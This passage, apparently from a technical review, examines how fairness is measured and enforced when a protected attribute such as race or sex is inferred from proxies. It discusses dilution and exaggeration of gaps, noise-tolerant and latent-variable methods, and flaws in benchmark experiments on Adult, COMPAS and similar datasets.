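In the three-proxy example, 64.9% of the people assigned to group 1 and 76.6% of those assigned to group 0 are assigned correctly. The factor is 0.649 + 0.766 − 1 = 0.415, so a 20-point gap between the real groups appears as a gap of about 8 points between the inferred groups.

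The condition usually fails when the predictor and the attribute model share features. Members of group 1 whom the attribute model assigns to group 0 have proxy values that are unusual for their group, and a predictor that uses those proxies will treat them differently from other members. The table compares three lenders in the three-proxy example, and the sign shows which group does better.

| Lender's rule | True gap | Gap between assigned groups | Probability-weighted gap |
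|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, regardless of proxies | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Approves everyone with a "1" on the second proxy | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Approves only patterns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

The first lender satisfies the condition only because something other than the proxies connects its decisions to the group. In that case, weighting by probabilities shrinks the measured gap even more than hard assignment does. The other two lenders base their decisions entirely on the proxies, so weighting by probabilities gives the exact gap, while hard assignment overstates one lender's gap and hides the other's.

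Concealment is the most serious of these errors for training, because the penalty favors rules that look fair between the assigned groups. A lender using only these three proxies could have no gap between the assigned groups and a gap of up to 0.19 between the real ones.

Soft assignment is the right choice when the posterior uses every feature the predictor uses, but it does not always correct for a weak attribute model.

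### Evidence from insurance audits

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang showed both dilution and exaggeration in one dataset. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average motor premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. They also assigned each voter the most likely race, using a version of BISG that includes first names.

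In a regression on assigned race, each group's coefficient is a mixture of the true group effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\beta_j]=\frac{\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde n_j},$$

where n_{k→j} is the number of people from true group k assigned to group j, and ñ_j is the total number assigned to j. Of the people assigned to the Black group, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white. About a third of Black voters were in the group assigned as white.

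With reported race, the difference in monthly premiums between Black and white voters was 2.66. Mixing the groups should by itself have reduced the difference to 1.71, but with assigned race the regression gave 3.42, which is twice that and well above the true difference.

Xin and colleagues trace the excess to errors that vary with a ZIP code's racial make-up and economic conditions. The method is more likely to assign people to the group that predominates where they live, and premiums also depend on where they live. The second lender in the table above is a simple version of the same problem. With controls for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was 1.74 with reported race and 2.27 with assigned race.

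The effect is easy to find in this dataset because premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and gender. Actual premiums also depend on driving records and vehicles, so the distortion may be smaller in an insurer's own data. But latent-variable methods are prone to the same problem, since they infer the group from many of the features that the predictor uses.

### Training that allows for errors in the group

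If the errors are random within each true group, the remedy is simple. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) keeps an ordinary fair training algorithm and tightens its tolerance τ to

$$\tau'=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\tau,$$

where α and β are the shares of the two assigned groups whose members belong to the other group. In the three-proxy example, this is the dilution factor again, so an allowed gap of 5 points becomes 2.1. A tolerance of zero needs no adjustment, because under this noise model exact fairness toward the noisy groups is exact fairness toward the real ones. More noise still requires a larger sample.

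*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) covers attributes with more than two categories. The analyst must know the probability that a member of each group is labelled as a member of each other group. The method then finds a nearly optimal classifier with guarantees for both accuracy and fairness. In tests on COMPAS and other data with artificially flipped labels, it usually achieved a better trade-off than earlier noise-tolerant methods. These tests favour the method because the flips, unlike an attribute model's errors, are unrelated to a person's features.

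Robust training requires less precise knowledge of the errors. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is fair to the noisy ones. It also gives two training methods that guarantee fairness to the true groups, and in two case studies these did better than relying on the noisy groups directly. The guarantees depend on correct assumptions about the errors, and an analyst who has never observed S has little basis for choosing those assumptions. Allowing for larger errors is safer but restricts the predictor more, which can reduce its accuracy.

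### The case for weak proxies

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) makes a more optimistic argument, but first shows how misleading an uncorrected proxy can be. With race guessed from surnames in the COMPAS data, models appeared to have disparities of 0.02, while the true disparities exceeded 0.10. Random forests also appeared fairer than decision trees when measured with the proxy, but were actually less fair.

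The proposed remedy is to estimate the proxies' error rates and correct for them. This requires three proxies that are each better than chance and whose errors are independent given the true group. How often the three guesses agree or disagree then determines the error rates, through the same kind of equations that identify a mixture model from three features. If the visible gap is 8.3 points and the dilution factor is 0.415, the corrected gap is 8.3/0.415 = 20 points. The correction also multiplies the sampling error by 1/0.415, or about 2.4.

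Because prediction and proxy errors may be related, the full method estimates the error rates separately for each predicted outcome. This avoids the assumption behind the dilution formula, but the proxies must still be independent given the true group among people with the same predicted outcome. A decision computed from the proxies will generally violate that requirement. For example, the third lender in the earlier table approves people with a "1" on exactly one of the second and third proxies, so among its approved applicants each of these proxies determines the other.

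In the main COMPAS experiment, three classifiers guessed race from names with an average accuracy of 69%, and the true disparity was about 0.2. For demographic parity, the estimates had these errors, as percentages of the true gap:

| Estimate | Range of errors across seven models |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected, hard assignment | 41–51% |
| Weighted by group probabilities | 58–67% |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for everyone | 11–31% |
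| Corrected, separate error rates for each outcome | 15–45% |

The second row fits the theory. The risk models did not use names, so the race probabilities lacked information that the predictions contained, and weighting made the dilution worse. The simpler correction did best. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their assumptions failing within the smaller subsets. All three classifiers relied on names, so their errors were unlikely to be fully independent.

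The correction also helped in training. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the task was to detect smiles at equal rates for men and women. Training on noisy gender labels left a parity gap of 0.058, while the corrected versions reduced it to between 0.015 and 0.045 with slightly higher accuracy. Training on true gender labels left a gap of 0.021. This test was easier than one on a credit dataset would be, because the researchers added random noise to one good gender classifier and simulated the other two proxies.

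Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies because these reveal less about each person. If a proxy gets gender wrong 40% of the time at random, seeing its guess changes the odds about someone's gender by a factor of at most 1.5. This protects people better than an accurate proxy would, but only if the errors are random. A model that is reliably right about some people and wrong about others offers much less protection.

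### Multiaccurate proxies

The error formula in the favourable case suggests a weaker goal than a correct posterior. The posterior's errors are harmless if they are uncorrelated with every predictor the lender might choose. For demographic parity, Diana and colleagues require an estimate ẑ(x) to satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S\,h(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[S]}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat z(X)\,h(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat z(X)]}$$

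for every classifier h in the class the lender will use, and likewise for every other group. This property is called multiaccuracy. For equal error rates, the condition applies to the regions where each classifier makes mistakes, and these depend on the label. Training the estimate therefore requires either sample labels from the kinds of tasks for which the lender will use it, or the assumption that the labels follow some rule from a known class of limited complexity.

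Linear regression shows why ensuring fairness toward the real group can be easier than predicting who belongs to it. When group membership S is regressed on the features, the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature and so with every linear score. A linear score therefore has the same covariance with the fitted values as with S, even if the regression explains only 5% of the variation in S.

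The proxy has to be multiaccurate for the predictors that the lender actually trains. A proxy that works for linear scores may fail for a neural network, which can find patterns in the residuals. A larger obstacle is that building such a proxy requires the true value of S for a sample of people. Neither SRCVAE nor FairWS has a term in its objective that enforces multiaccuracy, and an analyst cannot check for it without any true values of S.

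### New gaps from removing group information

Making a model fair to the real groups on one measure can also create a disparity on another. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, September 2026) examined this with five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The researchers had the true groups, so proxy errors did not affect the results. They compared ordinary training with methods that remove group information from a model's internal representation, either overall or separately among people with the same label.

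In their main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had the lower rate. The results on a Dutch dataset show the conflict:

| Training | AUC for predicting Y | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group information removed overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Group information removed within each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

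Removing group information overall almost eliminated the parity gap but made the equalized-odds gap six times as large. The equalized-odds gap also grew on three of the other four tabular datasets, but it shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks.

Demographic parity and equalized odds also responded differently to a change in the population. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data where the groups' base rates differed but the distribution of features given group and label stayed the same. In models trained for demographic parity, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. In models trained for equalized odds, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03. A lender that trains for demographic parity can therefore lose it when repayment rates change in one group, even if its attribute model is perfect.

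## What the benchmark experiments show

Researchers test these methods on datasets that record the protected attribute S. They withhold S while fitting the attribute model and training the predictor, then use it to measure how fair the predictions are. Grari and colleagues reported results for SRCVAE in 2021 and 2022, Zhu and Wang for FairWS in 2022, and Lin and Booth for their mixture model in April 2026.

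| Dataset | People | Label | Hidden attribute | Proxies | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 45,000 | Income over $50,000 | Sex | Age, marital status, relationship status | All three |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | Married or not | Age | Links between similar customers | FairWS |
| Animate | 12,772 | Favourite titles rank in the top 400 on average | Average score for favourites above 8 | Text of reviews | FairWS |
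| COMPAS | 11,750 | Reoffending | Race | Risk score, age, crime rate, sex | Mixture |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | Heart arrhythmia | Sex | Heart-trace measurements | Mixture |

SRCVAE uses a causal graph instead of a list of proxies. Grari and colleagues also tested it on Default, the dataset of credit-card customers. All three teams averaged their results over five runs. Grari and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, while Lin and Booth used a 70/30 split. For Adult and Animate, Zhu and Wang used half of the data for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. For Credit Defaulter, they trained on only 2,000 people.

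### Results on Adult

In the training runs that Grari and colleagues describe in their text, SRCVAE's P-rule rose from 29.5% at a penalty weight of 0 to 83.1% at 0.5. Their plot of the final predictions shows 31.8% and 88.3% for the same weights, so results may vary by several points between runs. At a weight of 0.45, the plot shows only 70.4%. Raising the weight by 0.05 therefore took the model from well below the 80% benchmark to well above it, and an analyst without data on S could not have seen the change.

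Grari and colleagues compare methods by plotting accuracy against fairness over a range of penalty weights. An adversarial method that received the true attribute did best throughout. SRCVAE came next, ahead of FairRF, KSMOTE and another method that penalizes known proxies, except at very low levels of fairness. When fairness was measured by equalized odds, SRCVAE also beat adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the worst-case method of Lahoti and colleagues. This design is the most informative of the three because it compares the methods' accuracy at the same level of fairness.

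Zhu and Wang instead report one setting for each method:

| Training on Adult | Accuracy | TPR gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.089 |
| Penalty on true sex | 0.845 | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| FairRF | 0.832 | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| FairWS | 0.842 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| FairWS with the mutual-information term | 0.833 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

FairWS appears to do better with an inferred attribute than the same kind of penalty does with true sex, but it also lost more accuracy. A heavier penalty on true sex would presumably have reduced the parity gap further. For each percentage point of accuracy lost, the gap fell by 2.8 points with true sex, 2.5 with FairWS, 1.9 with the mutual-information term, and 1.0 with FairRF. These ratios are rough, since each further reduction in the gap usually lowers accuracy more, but the true attribute ranks first, as it does in the plots for SRCVAE.

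The lead over the true attribute is also statistically weak. The gap of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.019 over five runs, so it is less than 1.5 standard errors below the true attribute's 0.058.

### Results on other datasets

FairWS did less well on the graph data. On Credit Defaulter, the version with the mutual-information term reduced the parity gap from 0.101 to 0.074, a 27% fall compared with 48% on Adult. Accuracy fell from 0.731 to 0.719. The TPR gap fell only slightly, from 0.159 to 0.145, and a penalty on true age reduced it only to 0.137.

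On Animate, the parity gap fell from 0.391 to 0.263, about the same as with the true attribute, while accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.732. This dataset is an odd test of fairness because the label depends on how highly a user's favourite titles rank on the website, the hidden attribute depends on how highly the user scores them, and the rankings depend partly on scores.

FairRF has much smaller parity gaps on these two datasets, 0.008 and 0.010, but its accuracy is only about 0.56 on both. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction would produce results like these. FairRF needs numerical proxies, so Zhu and Wang converted the links and reviews into vectors and applied the penalty to those. A lighter penalty might have given a more useful comparison.

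Grari and colleagues report a larger advantage for SRCVAE over competing methods on Default than on Adult. They attribute this to the causal graph, which they say helps more when the features are less obviously correlated with the attribute. However, their plots for Default cover P-rules of roughly 80% to 90%, and the two error-rate gaps sum to only about 0.02 to 0.04. There was little unfairness to remove, so the results are modest evidence that SRCVAE can correct a large disparity when proxies are weak.

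### How well the models recovered the attribute

Lin and Booth give the AUC for predicting the hidden attribute on three datasets. The FairWS figures for Adult match those that Zhu and Wang published.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairWS | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| FairWS with mutual information | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mixture | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

FairWS scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on Credit Defaulter and Animate. It scored much closer to chance on COMPAS and Arrhythmia, and neither method was consistently better than the other.

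The figures for Arrhythmia are particularly uncertain. With 452 people in two equal groups, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of 0.027 around 0.5, which rises to 0.05 for the 136 people in a 30% test set. Class numbers are arbitrary, so whoever computes the AUC must choose which class represents women. Choosing the better match puts even a useless model's AUC slightly above 0.5.

The results on Adult look more encouraging, but one of the proxies, the relationship field, nearly reveals a person's sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the dataset, lists "Husband" and "Wife" among the field's six values. About 60% of the men in the training file are husbands, so a rule that classifies every husband as a man and everyone else as a woman is right for about 60% of men and almost all women. This rule requires no model fitting, and its AUC of about 0.80 is higher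 than that of every method in the table.

An analyst who wanted to infer sex would read that column directly. Adult therefore tests whether a model can find a strong proxy on its own, and the models only partly succeeded. It doesn't test whether a model can combine several weak proxies, which is the case where latent-variable methods are best justified.

The relationship field may also help explain why FairWS still scored 0.67 with three randomly chosen proxies. If Zhu and Wang drew them from all 12 features, a quarter of the possible sets include the relationship field.

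Zhu and Wang measured these AUCs on the training data. This is less of a problem than it would be for an ordinary classifier, because the attribute model is never given S and so cannot memorize it. The fairness penalty also uses Z only for people in the training set. But the AUC would be too high if the researchers used it to choose the model's settings.

The choice of mixture model mattered more than the choice between a mixture and a VAE. Zhu and Wang's normal mixture had an AUC of 0.51. Lin and Booth got 0.70 from the same three proxies with a mixture that treats age as a number and the other two as categories. The normal mixture was therefore a poor baseline. On Adult, FairWS's AUC is about 0.25 higher than the normal mixture's, but only about 0.06 higher than that of Lin and Booth's mixture.

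### Whether the gains come from the inferred group

A smaller gap doesn't prove that a method found the right group, because a penalty can also reduce the gap by weakening the predictor in general. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with FairRF suggest that this happens on Adult. Randomly chosen features gave a smaller parity gap than the proxies the researchers chose (0.057 compared with 0.066), with nearly the same accuracy (0.830 compared with 0.832). The chosen proxies did better on the TPR gap (0.025 compared with 0.041), and on COMPAS they did better on both gaps and on accuracy.

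The weights that FairRF learned support the same conclusion. In one analysis on Adult, Zhao and colleagues gave FairRF four candidate proxies. It assigned a weight of zero to relationship status, which had a correlation of 0.58 with sex, because penalizing that feature would have reduced accuracy too much. Almost all the weight went to age and work class, whose correlations with sex were 0.05 and 0.14. By the correlation bound given earlier, predictions that are uncorrelated with work class can still have a correlation of 0.99 with sex.

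FairWS could benefit from the same effect. Zhu and Wang report how random proxies change the AUC, but not how they change the final accuracy and fairness gaps. If random proxies reduced the parity gap nearly as much as the chosen ones, inferring sex would explain little of the improvement.

### Copied baselines and mixed measures

Several rows in the three papers' tables come from the same set of baseline experiments. On Adult, Zhu and Wang report exactly the same averages and standard deviations as Zhao and colleagues for the unpenalized model, ARL, the removal of all proxies, and FairRF. Zhao and colleagues tested on 30% of the data and Zhu and Wang on 25%, so separate experiments would almost certainly have produced different decimals. Lin and Booth repeat these rows too, although they describe a 70/30 split.

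KSMOTE's parity gap on Adult is 0.120 in the original table and in Lin and Booth's, but 0.012 in Zhu and Wang's. The 0.012 is almost certainly a typing error, because Zhu and Wang mark their own 0.046 as the best result in their table, even though 0.012 would be better.

KSMOTE's accuracy of 0.560 should also have raised questions, because a model that predicted a low income for everyone in Adult would be right about 75% of the time. Only about a quarter of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000. Outperforming this version of KSMOTE is weak evidence of how clustering would perform with proper tuning.

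Lin and Booth did rerun FairRF, and the results differ noticeably from the published ones:

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity column | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.171 |
| Penalty on true attribute | 0.845 | 0.058 | 0.674 | 0.122 |
| FairRF, published | 0.832 | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.143 |
| FairRF, rerun in 2026 | 0.846 | 0.075 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
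| Mixture | 0.837 | 0.058 | 0.678 | 0.132 |

On COMPAS, the rerun is better than the published result on both measures and almost equal to the mixture, with the same error-rate gap of 0.130. Inferring race therefore brought no clear benefit over penalizing the proxies directly. On Adult, the mixture's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.039 over five splits, twice its apparent loss of accuracy.

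In Lin and Booth's table, the gap on Adult falls from 0.089 to 0.058, a reduction of 35%, although they say that their method brings it close to zero and improves it by about 50%. Even the 35% mixes two measures, because the baseline rows give the gap between men and women, while the result for their own method is a "mean distance", which compares weighted averages between the inferred groups. Lin and Booth don't say which measure they used for the FairRF rerun.

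As the previous section showed, a gap between inferred groups can be very different from the gap between the real ones. If 70% of the people in each inferred group really belong to it and the errors are random, a gap of 0.058 between the inferred groups would correspond to a gap of 0.145 between the real ones. The errors are unlikely to be random here, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than 0.145, and we can't tell which from the table.

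The error-rate column has a similar inconsistency. Zhao and colleagues report only the TPR gap, but Lin and Booth define their measure as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. That definition is stricter, so this comparison may be unfair to the mixture.

FairRF and FairWS both define their gaps as differences in average predicted probability, not in approval rates. A covariance penalty rewards shrinking every prediction toward 0.5, which would reduce these gaps without changing any decision at a cutoff of 0.5.

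Results for SRCVAE and FairWS are hard to compare even on the same dataset. If an unpenalized model had both the P-rule of 29.5% in one paper and the parity gap of 0.089 in the other, it would predict the favourable label for 12.6% of one sex and 3.7% of the other. Those rates are implausibly low when a quarter of the population has that label. The two teams probably prepared the data or computed their measures differently.

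The cutoff also affects the measured gaps. When Parikh and colleagues used the default cutoff of 0.5, models trained to remove group information predicted few favourable outcomes on Adult and COMPAS, which shrank both the parity and equalized-odds gaps. For example, a lender that approves 4% of one group and 2% of the other has a parity gap of only 0.02 but a P-rule of 50%. In the same study, a model trained on a version of Adult with a wider difference in base rates had a parity gap of 0.08 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.38. Results tables with a low parity gap should therefore also include the approval rates and both error-rate gaps.

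### Whether tuning used the hidden attribute

An experiment doesn't show that a method works without S if S was used to choose the method's settings. Zhu and Wang say they tuned the baselines by grid search on the validation data, but they don't say what criterion they used. For FairWS they give penalty weights as specific as 0.017 and 0.00042. Tuning for accuracy alone would normally give a weight of zero, so they must have considered fairness in some way. They may have measured it against Z, but they used true sex to study how β affects recovery, and the β they used on Adult is in the range that did best in that analysis.

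Zhao and colleagues also tuned hyperparameters by grid search on validation data. When they analyzed the proxy weights, they chose settings that achieved fairness without losing much accuracy, which suggests they measured fairness with the true groups.

Grari and colleagues report results for SRCVAE over a range of penalty weights, so their comparison depends less on any one setting. They still needed S to draw the curves and to compare different sizes of Z.

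Lin and Booth come closest to the conditions an analyst would face. They screened the proxies, fitted the mixture and chose the settings on the training data alone, and their mean distance requires only the inferred groups. But on Adult, this procedure started from proxies that earlier researchers had selected.

Even with S available, tuning can make a method look fairer than it is. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains that repeatedly measuring the parity gap on the same data while searching for settings can bias the estimate of the gap on future data. The researchers created additional datasets for tuning to avoid this.

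Ordinary training choices can matter as much as the fairness method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tuned the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay separately for each method on each image dataset. The choice of optimizer, and whether training started from a pretrained model, consistently affected the balance between accuracy and fairness. The paper criticizes many earlier studies for keeping such settings fixed across methods and datasets. Zhao and colleagues used the same optimizer and initial learning rate for every method except KSMOTE, and Zhu and Wang kept both fixed across all three datasets. Differences of one or two percentage points between methods could easily come from these fixed settings.

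### Independent comparisons

Independent tests of the latent-variable methods are scarce. Lin and Booth's 2026 results for FairWS on COMPAS and Arrhythmia cover only how well it recovers the attribute, not how fair the final predictions are. No one appears to have published a rerun of SRCVAE in 2025 or 2026. None of the three main papers compares its final predictions with those of another latent-variable method, so we cannot tell which of the three works best.

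The broadest independent comparison covers related methods. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) tested 14 classifiers on four datasets about health insurance, employment, law-school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. Two of the classifiers had no fairness constraint, seven used the recorded sex, three allowed for errors in it, and two sought fairness without using it. They flipped the recorded sex at random with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, ran each experiment ten times, and measured fairness using the true sex.

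Methods designed for noisy attributes did not consistently beat simpler ones. The soft group assignment method from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) had poor and unstable accuracy on all four datasets. Simply reweighting each combination of group and label worked well despite the noise. ARL, which never uses sex in training, also worked well. On three of the four datasets, it was about as fair as methods that use sex in training.

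Some of these results reflect the data more than the methods, so they are less reassuring than they seem for analysts with a poor estimate of S. When the recorded sex is flipped with probability 0.5, it contains no information about actual sex. Most of the fair classifiers still came close to equalized odds at that setting, so they can't have done so by using the recorded groups. Ordinary logistic regression and random forests were already roughly fair on the law-school and diabetes data.

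The fairness measure can also hide disparities, because Ghosh and colleagues average the signed differences in TPR and FPR, which can cancel. If women's TPR were 20 points below men's and their FPR 20 points above, the measure would be zero. Random flips are also easier to handle than an attribute model's errors.

ARL's good result applies only to error rates. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ARL raised the parity gap from 0.089 to 0.141 on Adult and from 0.171 to 0.286 on COMPAS, while reducing the TPR gap on both. A latent-variable method should therefore have to beat ARL when the goal is equalized odds. For demographic parity, the more relevant baseline is FairRF, which nearly matched the mixture on COMPAS when Lin and Booth reran it.

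## Using outside group data to anchor, tune and audit

Group labels for a few hundred people, collected for example through a voluntary survey, can show which hidden cause the latent variable represents. The analyst cannot determine this from unlabelled data. Such labels can also help the analyst choose the model's settings and audit the finished predictor, but an audit needs labels for far more people.

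### Adding known groups to the VAE

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, treat the group as a discrete latent variable that some people have disclosed. A second latent vector U represents everything else about the person. In the version below, everyone's Y is known and nobody misreports their group. Let π_s be the share of group s in the population, and m_s the probability that one of its members does not answer. For someone who reports group s, the loss is

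$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid s,y,u)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\big)-\log\pi_s-\log(1-m_s)-\log q(s\mid x).$$

The last term trains the encoder's group classifier, q(s | x), on the disclosed answer. For someone who doesn't answer, the loss averages over the possible groups:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x)\,\tilde q(s\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid s,y,u)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q(s\mid x)\,\|\,\pi\big)-\sum_s\tilde q(s\mid x)\log m_s.$$

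Here q̃(s | x) is proportional to q(s | x) m_s, because declining to answer is evidence about a person's group. If members of group 1 are twice as likely as others to withhold their group, someone whose features give a 0.5 probability of belonging to group 1 has a 0.67 probability after declining to answer.

The model can estimate m_s because the respondents' data show how common each feature is in each group. Suppose 100 people report group 1, 300 report group 0 and 600 don't answer. A feature appears in 60% of those who report group 1, 20% of those who report group 0 and 40% of the nonrespondents. If whether people answer depends only on their group, half of the nonrespondents must belong to group 1. Group 1 then has 400 members, 75% of whom did not answer, and makes up 40% of the population, compared with 25% of respondents. This estimate is wrong if, for example, people with the feature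 are more willing to answer than others in their group.

On Adult, with sex as S, the model estimated non-response rates of 0.43 and 0.86 when the true rates were 0.4 and 0.8. When the true rates were 0.2 and 0.4, it estimated 0.32 and 0.35, a gap of 0.03 between the sexes instead of 0.2. The published loss also counts log(1 − m_s) twice for people who answer. This alone would lower the estimate for a true rate of 0.8 to 0.67, so an implementation should count the term once, as above.

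A small labelled share may not be enough to anchor the model. In the earlier example, three proxies depended weakly on the group and strongly on wealth. If a two-class model of those proxies represents wealth instead of the group, its log-likelihood rises by 0.035 per unlabelled person and falls by 0.163 per labelled person. The wrong classes therefore fit better whenever fewer than about 18% of people have labels, however large the dataset. With 3% labelled, the analyst would have to multiply the labelled terms by about seven for the group to fit as well as wealth. The vector U in Jiang and colleagues' model reduces this danger because it can represent wealth, but the model does not require it to do so.

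Jiang and colleagues train the attribute model and the predictor together so that both can use the same learned features. Training could then lower the fairness penalty by moving people between inferred groups, so they treat the group probabilities as constants when computing the penalty's gradient. Results were usually worse without this step.

### Known group proportions

Census proportions are a weaker anchor. Fixing π removes one unknown, but a two-class model of two yes-or-no proxies still has four unknowns and only three equations. Any other equally common trait would also fit the prior. The proportions must also match the people in the dataset. Men make up 67.5% of the Adult dataset (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, *Beyond Internal Data*, 2025), so a prior of one half would be wrong.

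Group proportions for many small areas are more useful than a single overall proportion. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of applicants in one area and 50% in another, and a feature appears in 24% of applicants in the first area and 40% in the second. If each group has the same rate of the feature in both areas, the rate must be 60% in group 1 and 20% in group 0. An analyst can calculate these rates without knowing any individual's group.

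### Classifiers trained on partial labels

*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) introduces FairDSR, which applies the fairness constraint only where the predicted group is fairly certain. The method trains a group classifier on the people with known S, then runs it repeatedly while dropping random units of the network. Averaging the results gives each person a probability for each group, and the entropy of those probabilities measures uncertainty. The predictor trains only on people whose entropy is below a threshold. The threshold of 0.30 for Adult keeps people whose more likely group has a probability of at least 0.91, while the threshold of 0.60 for COMPAS lowers this minimum to about 0.71.

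These are the results with 20% of people labelled:

| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.851 | 0.171 | 0.681 | 0.285 |
| True groups | 0.829 | 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.032 |
| Predicted groups, everyone | 0.829 | 0.009 | 0.634 | 0.049 |
| Predicted groups, certain cases only | 0.830 | 0.007 | 0.676 | 0.085 |
| Predicted groups, weighted by certainty | 0.846 | 0.032 | 0.672 | 0.027 |
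| FairRF, no labels | 0.838 | 0.162 | 0.669 | 0.289 |

On Adult, the labels mattered much more than the filter. An ordinary classifier trained on the labels removed almost the whole gap, while FairRF, which had no labels, barely reduced it.

Kenfack and colleagues also varied the labelled share of Adult from 3%, or about 1,465 people, to 20%. With fewer labels, accuracy was slightly lower but fairness was maintained, and the filtered method still did better than using everyone's predicted group. However, sex is easy to infer in Adult, where their classifier was right 85% of the time. It was right only 68% of the time on a newer census dataset, and they did not repeat the test there. They also tuned the threshold on 10% of the training data. If that step used true groups, the method needed labels for more than 3% of the data.

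Their reason for filtering is that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is hard to infer. This is partly right, because if everyone in a subset has an a(x) close to 0.5, predictions based on the same features cannot covary much with S within that subset. But the filter ignores differences between subsets. Suppose group membership is easy to infer for half of all applicants, 10% of whom belong to group 1, and uncertain for the other half, 50% of whom belong to group 1. A lender that approves 60% of the first half and 30% of the second, regardless of group, has no gap within either half, but overall it approves 49% of group 0 and 35% of group 1.

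*Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, introduced FDVAE, a variational autoencoder for partly missing attributes. The November 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues lists it alongside FairDSR. Like FGLISA, the method for linked people described earlier, FDVAE uses an HGR penalty to separate the group from everything else and must reproduce the known values of S.

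The reported recovery of S is poor for a method with so many labels. In the test that hid fewer labels, S was missing for 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the other, and the accuracy of recovering S on Adult was 0.675. If men make up the usual 67.5% of that dataset, guessing "man" for everyone would be equally accurate. Assuming men are the favoured group, that guess would be right for about 81% of the people with hidden labels. The paper's final fairness loss compares the predictions of an auxiliary classifier and doesn't involve the main predictor. An implementation should use the main predictor's probabilities there, as Jiang and colleagues do.

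APOD, another method in the survey, has annotators label people selected from subgroups that are underrepresented or often misclassified. This should get more out of a small labelling budget, but an annotator's judgement of someone's race may differ from that person's own answer. The selected people are also not a random sample, so an audit can't simply average over them.

### Choosing settings with a small labelled set

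The analyst can choose the proxies and the size of Z by measuring how well Z predicts S. With 100 labelled people in each group, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.034. That is precise enough to show that Z is related to S, but not to choose between models with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77. If Z is a vector, the analyst has to train a small classifier to predict S from it and test that classifier on other labelled people.

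Choosing the penalty weight λ takes more data because it depends on the gap in decisions. With 500 labelled people in each group and half of them approved, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.032. If 20 settings all had a true gap of 0.10 and independent errors, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.04, and the analyst would pick that setting even though it was no better than the others. Errors measured on the same people are correlated, so the real effect is smaller. It is still sensible to try only a few values of λ and take the smallest one for which the gap's whole confidence interval is within the tolerated range. The final audit then needs data on people who weren't used to choose λ.

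### Checks that need no labels

An analyst without labels can refit the attribute model with different random seeds, match up the class numbers across runs, and compare each person's a(x). If the runs disagree, the data do not determine Z. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the model has found the intended group, since in the wealth example every good fit would find wealth.

Simulation can test whether the posteriors are calibrated. The analyst generates artificial people from the fitted model, refits the model to their data, and checks whether about 70% of those with a posterior near 0.7 for class 1 really belong to it. This can expose a poor encoder, a bad local maximum or too small a sample, but not a false assumption, because the simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions. A tougher test includes a second hidden cause in the simulation but leaves it out of the fitted model. In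 the wealth example, this would show how poorly the inferred classes match the group.

The assumed causal graph also needs testing. For SRCVAE, the analyst can move doubtful features between X_c, which S does not influence, and X_d, which it does, then check whether a predictor trained with one graph is also fair toward the groups inferred with another. If it isn't, the result depends on which graph is right. But if all the graphs omit wealth, the results may be consistent across them and still be wrong.

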